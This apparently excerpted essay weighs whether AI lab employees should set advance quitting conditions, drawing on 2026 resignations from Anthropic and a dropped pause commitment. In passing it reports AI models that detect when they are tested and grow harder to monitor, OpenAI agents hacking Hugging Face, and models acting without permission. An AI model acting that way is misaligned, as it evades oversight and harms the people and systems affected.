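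An employee who promises to leave if her company breaks its safety policy may find that the company changes the policy first, so her condition is never met. She can prevent this by keeping a dated copy and tying her promise to that text, or by describing the conduct she objects to without mentioning the policy. An outside judge can compare the old and new wording without having sat through the meetings that made the change seem natural, but may lack the expertise to tell whether the company has dropped a useful protection or replaced a test that didn't work. A rewritten policy is therefore usually a better reason to reassess than to resign automatically.

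The Carnegie Endowment points out that company commitments let people agree on what a situation would require without agreeing that major risks are imminent. Personal conditions have the same advantage, since an applicant and a sceptical friend can agree on what she should do if something happens, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

Her colleagues may be right. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that colleagues might change an employee's mind with good arguments, and that her beliefs could improve as a result. Her judgement is more independent before she joins, but she also knows less about the company then than she will later. The researcher might learn, for instance, that the company held back its test results because they would have helped someone build a weapon. Resigning over the delay would then be a mistake.

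A reassessment point leaves as much room for a rationalisation as for an argument like this. The friend can help by asking to hear the whole argument and considering whether the researcher would have accepted it before she joined, though this works badly if the argument depends on confidential facts. The friend can also consider timing, because a change of mind that the researcher explains in month 10 is more credible than one she first mentions in month 18, a week after the event.

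### What if every cautious employee leaves?

If quitting conditions worked perfectly, the only employees left at a company could be those who never set any. Wiblin raised a similar worry with Mowshowitz in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that if everyone concerned about existential risk refuses to work at the AI companies, the people who work there will be those who aren't worried, and they will have a culture of dismissing the concern.

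Mowshowitz thought this was a poor argument. He said animal advocates would immediately see that joining a factory farming company to argue for slightly bigger cages was a bad plan. He also thought colleagues would not believe someone who called the work catastrophic while helping to do it. Wiblin replied that people are much less certain about the dangers of AI, so an employee open to new evidence might change minds, but he was sceptical of taking a job for this reason alone. Mowshowitz's objection is more convincing for someone building the next model than for someone whose tests could delay its release.

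Todd thought few people last at a company whose mission they reject, and pointed out that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left over the years. But he also called a world in which no worried people work at the top companies "pretty scary", and said that ideally each company would have some. The first few can do a lot of good because the easiest improvements are still available to them, and they may be able to raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong.

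If Todd is right, many cautious employees will leave eventually whether or not they set conditions. The conditions would mainly affect when they leave, and if several employees had adopted the same condition, they could all leave at once. When a commenter asked Elmore what would happen if the effective altruists at these companies all left, she said that almost nothing would change at the companies, and that the AI safety movement outside them would become clearer and more effective. She and Todd disagree largely about whether cautious employees change what a company does.

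A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* compared resigning to a nuclear bomb, because people who resign over ethics lose all their bargaining power with the company. Another commenter found it hard to imagine a large fraction of employees giving up their unvested stock options.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, tries to avoid this problem with a collective pledge. Researchers would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier lab signed. They could take leave, or keep coming to work but only work on safety. The trigger is easy to check, and safety researchers could stay in their jobs. However, the proposal doesn't specify N or K, and would start with a survey of whether anyone would sign.

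An individual can also promise something short of resignation, such as refusing a particular task, and can tie resignation to events that would make her job pointless. A company that releases models carelessly may need a good tester more than a careful company does, so if the invented researcher followed her note about unpublished results, she could leave just when she is most useful. She would do better to promise to leave if managers stop her team from running its tests or repeatedly ignore the results, because she could then achieve little by staying.

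## What do the resignations of 2026 show about quitting conditions?

Around the end of August 2026, three people left Anthropic and later explained their decisions publicly. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh had helped make the company's models more capable, and Joe Benton had worked on safety. None of them cited a condition they had set before joining.

### Three departures from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and that neither was acting responsibly. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be careful. Stanciuc (2026) reported that Coxon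 was leaving the industry in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The pressure to win, combined with models that were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor, led him to quit. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

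Nothing Coxon witnessed would have met a condition about misconduct by Anthropic. He left because of where he expected the race to lead. He could instead have written a condition about the technology, such as leaving once models could tell that they were being tested. He described this ability as a daily fact of the work. But he came to Anthropic from OpenAI and may already have known about it. If so, it was a reason not to take the job.

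He also gave up a lot of money, though there is no sign that he had promised to. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. The company was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. He still had shares in OpenAI, which must have made it easier to give up the money. Mowshowitz doubted that a worried person's views would survive three years at an AI company. Coxon was certainly worried after three years, though he did not say what he had believed at the start.

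Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's announcement. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that his concern was not about one company in particular. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that he wanted to show that outsiders can check.

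A list of things Anthropic must not do would probably not have covered Benton's departure, because he was leaving partly for work he could only do elsewhere. Conditions tied to accidents can also depend on luck. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but Benton thought this was partly luck. If employees at both companies had promised to quit after an attack of that size, only those at OpenAI would have had to leave, even though the difference in risk between the companies may have been small.

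*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a slower change of mind. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, then spent three months talking to people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and published the letter in late November.

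Zarkesh attributes employees' growing acceptance of risk much less to pay than to their belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. That belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a reason to keep distrusting the rivals, because anyone who comes to think better of OpenAI has to think worse of her own part in racing against it. Zarkesh began to question this reasoning while still at Anthropic, but saw "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

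This is good evidence that an employee can be biased without noticing, but it does not show whether a quitting condition would have helped. Zarkesh's later views may be biased too, since someone who has resigned also has a decision to justify, and some of those conversations were with critics of the companies. Still, the account suggests that an employee could word a condition by writing down what she would find unacceptable if a rival did it, then applying the same standard to her own company.

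### People who joined or stayed with the same fears

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A second team leader, Samuel Marks, also responded, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, he said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

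Hubinger and Coxon largely agreed about the danger and still made opposite decisions about their jobs. Financial incentives seem too simple an explanation. Benton pointed out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in it.

Joe Carlsmith had made the same choice as Hubinger, equally aware of the risks. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was joining the company to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, so a promise to resign on reaching that conclusion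 would have required him to resign on his first day.

Carlsmith also wrote about what would make him leave, so his is the closest of these cases to a public quitting condition. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He wrote that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be "a strong reason to leave". He can tell whether this has happened, and his readers can partly check, though he did not promise to resign if it does.

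He also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving, and to stay in touch with people who held a range of views. But he declined to commit in advance to resisting his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his own future conclusions. If he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. He thought his most likely reason for leaving would be that he could do better work elsewhere.

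Carlsmith also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. One reader asked him what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. An answer would have given him a second quitting condition, since he could have resolved to leave if those conditions were met and Anthropic stayed in the race.

### Would the dropped pause commitment have met a condition?

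Three months later, in February 2026, Anthropic gave up a commitment of just this kind. Zarkesh described it as a commitment to "unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions", and cited its removal as an example of safety policy yielding to competition. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) described it as a pledge to stop developing models if the company failed to control their risks.

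Suppose three employees each relied on this commitment when they joined, and each wrote a different promise to a friend. The table shows how a loyal employee and a sceptical one could read each promise by September 2026.

| Promise made before joining | Loyal reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I leave if the company abandons its pause commitment" | Anthropic gave up a promise to stop alone, but it can still pause and has done so | Anthropic met this condition on the day it removed the commitment |
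| "I leave if the company fails to pause when its policy says it must" | Anthropic has broken no rule, so there is no reason to go | Anthropic can no longer break the rule because it deleted it |
| "I leave if the company builds stronger models while it cannot control the ones it has" | Anthropic paused training to investigate when its models misbehaved | Its models acted without permission in the real world, and it is reportedly building stronger ones |

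The sceptic is right about the first promise, because it refers to the commitment, which Anthropic removed. The loyal employee could still argue that the promise was a mistake. Benton described colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. If so, a pause by one company might achieve little, and a commitment to pause unilaterally might be a bad policy.

She could also point to what Anthropic did afterwards. Zarkesh, who does not defend the company's overall record, credited it with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. However, these steps were voluntary and the company can stop them whenever it likes, whereas the old commitment was supposed to hold even when pausing was inconvenient. She also couldn't have known about these steps in February, when she would have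 had to decide based only on the deleted promise and the company's reasons for deleting it.

The second promise fails completely because Anthropic changed the policy first. The third still applies after any change of policy, but "control" is almost as easy to reinterpret as "reckless".

Carlsmith and Zarkesh had already interpreted an earlier change at Anthropic differently. The company once said it wanted to stay near the frontier of AI capabilities without pushing it forward, but later did push it forward. Carlsmith thought that breaking a commitment would count against the company, but that genuine reluctance that later gave way was different from a broken promise. Zarkesh saw the change as part of a long slide that ended with Anthropic treating progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anyone who relies on a company's stated intentions should therefore ask before joining whether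 they are promises, and write down the answer.

None of the three departures shows an employee quitting because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Benton and Zarkesh stayed for about six months after the change, and Benton did not mention it when he explained why he left. Coxon joined after the change. Before the change, Carlsmith had warned that companies can revise such policies even while following their own amendment procedures, so he had little reason to make this commitment a condition of staying.

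### Leave now, stay, or never join

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks researchers who prioritize safety should now leave frontier AI companies. He addressed *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), published on 8 October, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility of his life's work doing harm. Bengio called this motivated reasoning, as Zarkesh did a few weeks later.

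His advice is hard to combine with quitting conditions. If he is right, safety-minded employees should quit whether or not their conditions have been met, and unmet conditions could do harm by making them think it is still fine to stay.

Some critics say that people should never join frontier AI companies. They argue that safety research there mostly enables or excuses building stronger models, and leaves the hardest problems unsolved. They also doubt that a new recruit would be well placed to raise the alarm, because companies will restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff. And they don't expect a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to everyone, which would be a serious problem for an employee waiting for one.

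Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic is that a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study the most advanced models directly, publish evidence that they are dangerous, set good practice for the industry and support regulation. He thought the world was probably better with Anthropic than without it, but also that a person could do good inside a harmful company if their own work was useful enough. He was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would seriously hurt its business.

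Employees have also had some success by acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response to growing concern. The pauses also followed the hacking incidents, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Coxon himself asked researchers to call for different conditions at their companies, which they can do without resigning.

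The type of work matters. Coxon had a capabilities role, the kind that 80,000 Hours already warned against. Hubinger and Carlsmith do safety work that they think depends on being inside a company. Benton had that kind of job too, but decided he was needed more for independent scrutiny. Someone in a safety role could compare her job with outside jobs in the same way at each of her reassessment points.

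### What public resignations leave out

Three public accounts from one company are weak evidence of how often quitting conditions work. Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh may have made private promises that they did not mention. Other employees may have left quietly when a condition was met, and people who set strict conditions may have turned down the job because those conditions were already met.

The lack of evidence about employees who stayed is a bigger gap. Suppose 50 people at Anthropic had promised a friend that they would leave if the company dropped its pause commitment, and 5 did so while 45 decided that the change didn't count. If those 5 explained publicly why they left, outsiders would hear about the five conditions that worked but not the 45 that failed. If all 50 had instead chosen events that never happened, outsiders would hear nothing and couldn't tell whether any of the promises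 would have held.

Looking only at the people who stayed would be misleading in the other direction. Hubinger's public statement doesn't show whether he has firm quitting conditions that Anthropic hasn't met or has none at all.

Better evidence would require collecting people's quitting conditions before they join. A researcher outside the companies could collect dated conditions from new recruits, keep them confidential, and check two years later which events had happened, who had left, and who had reinterpreted their conditions.
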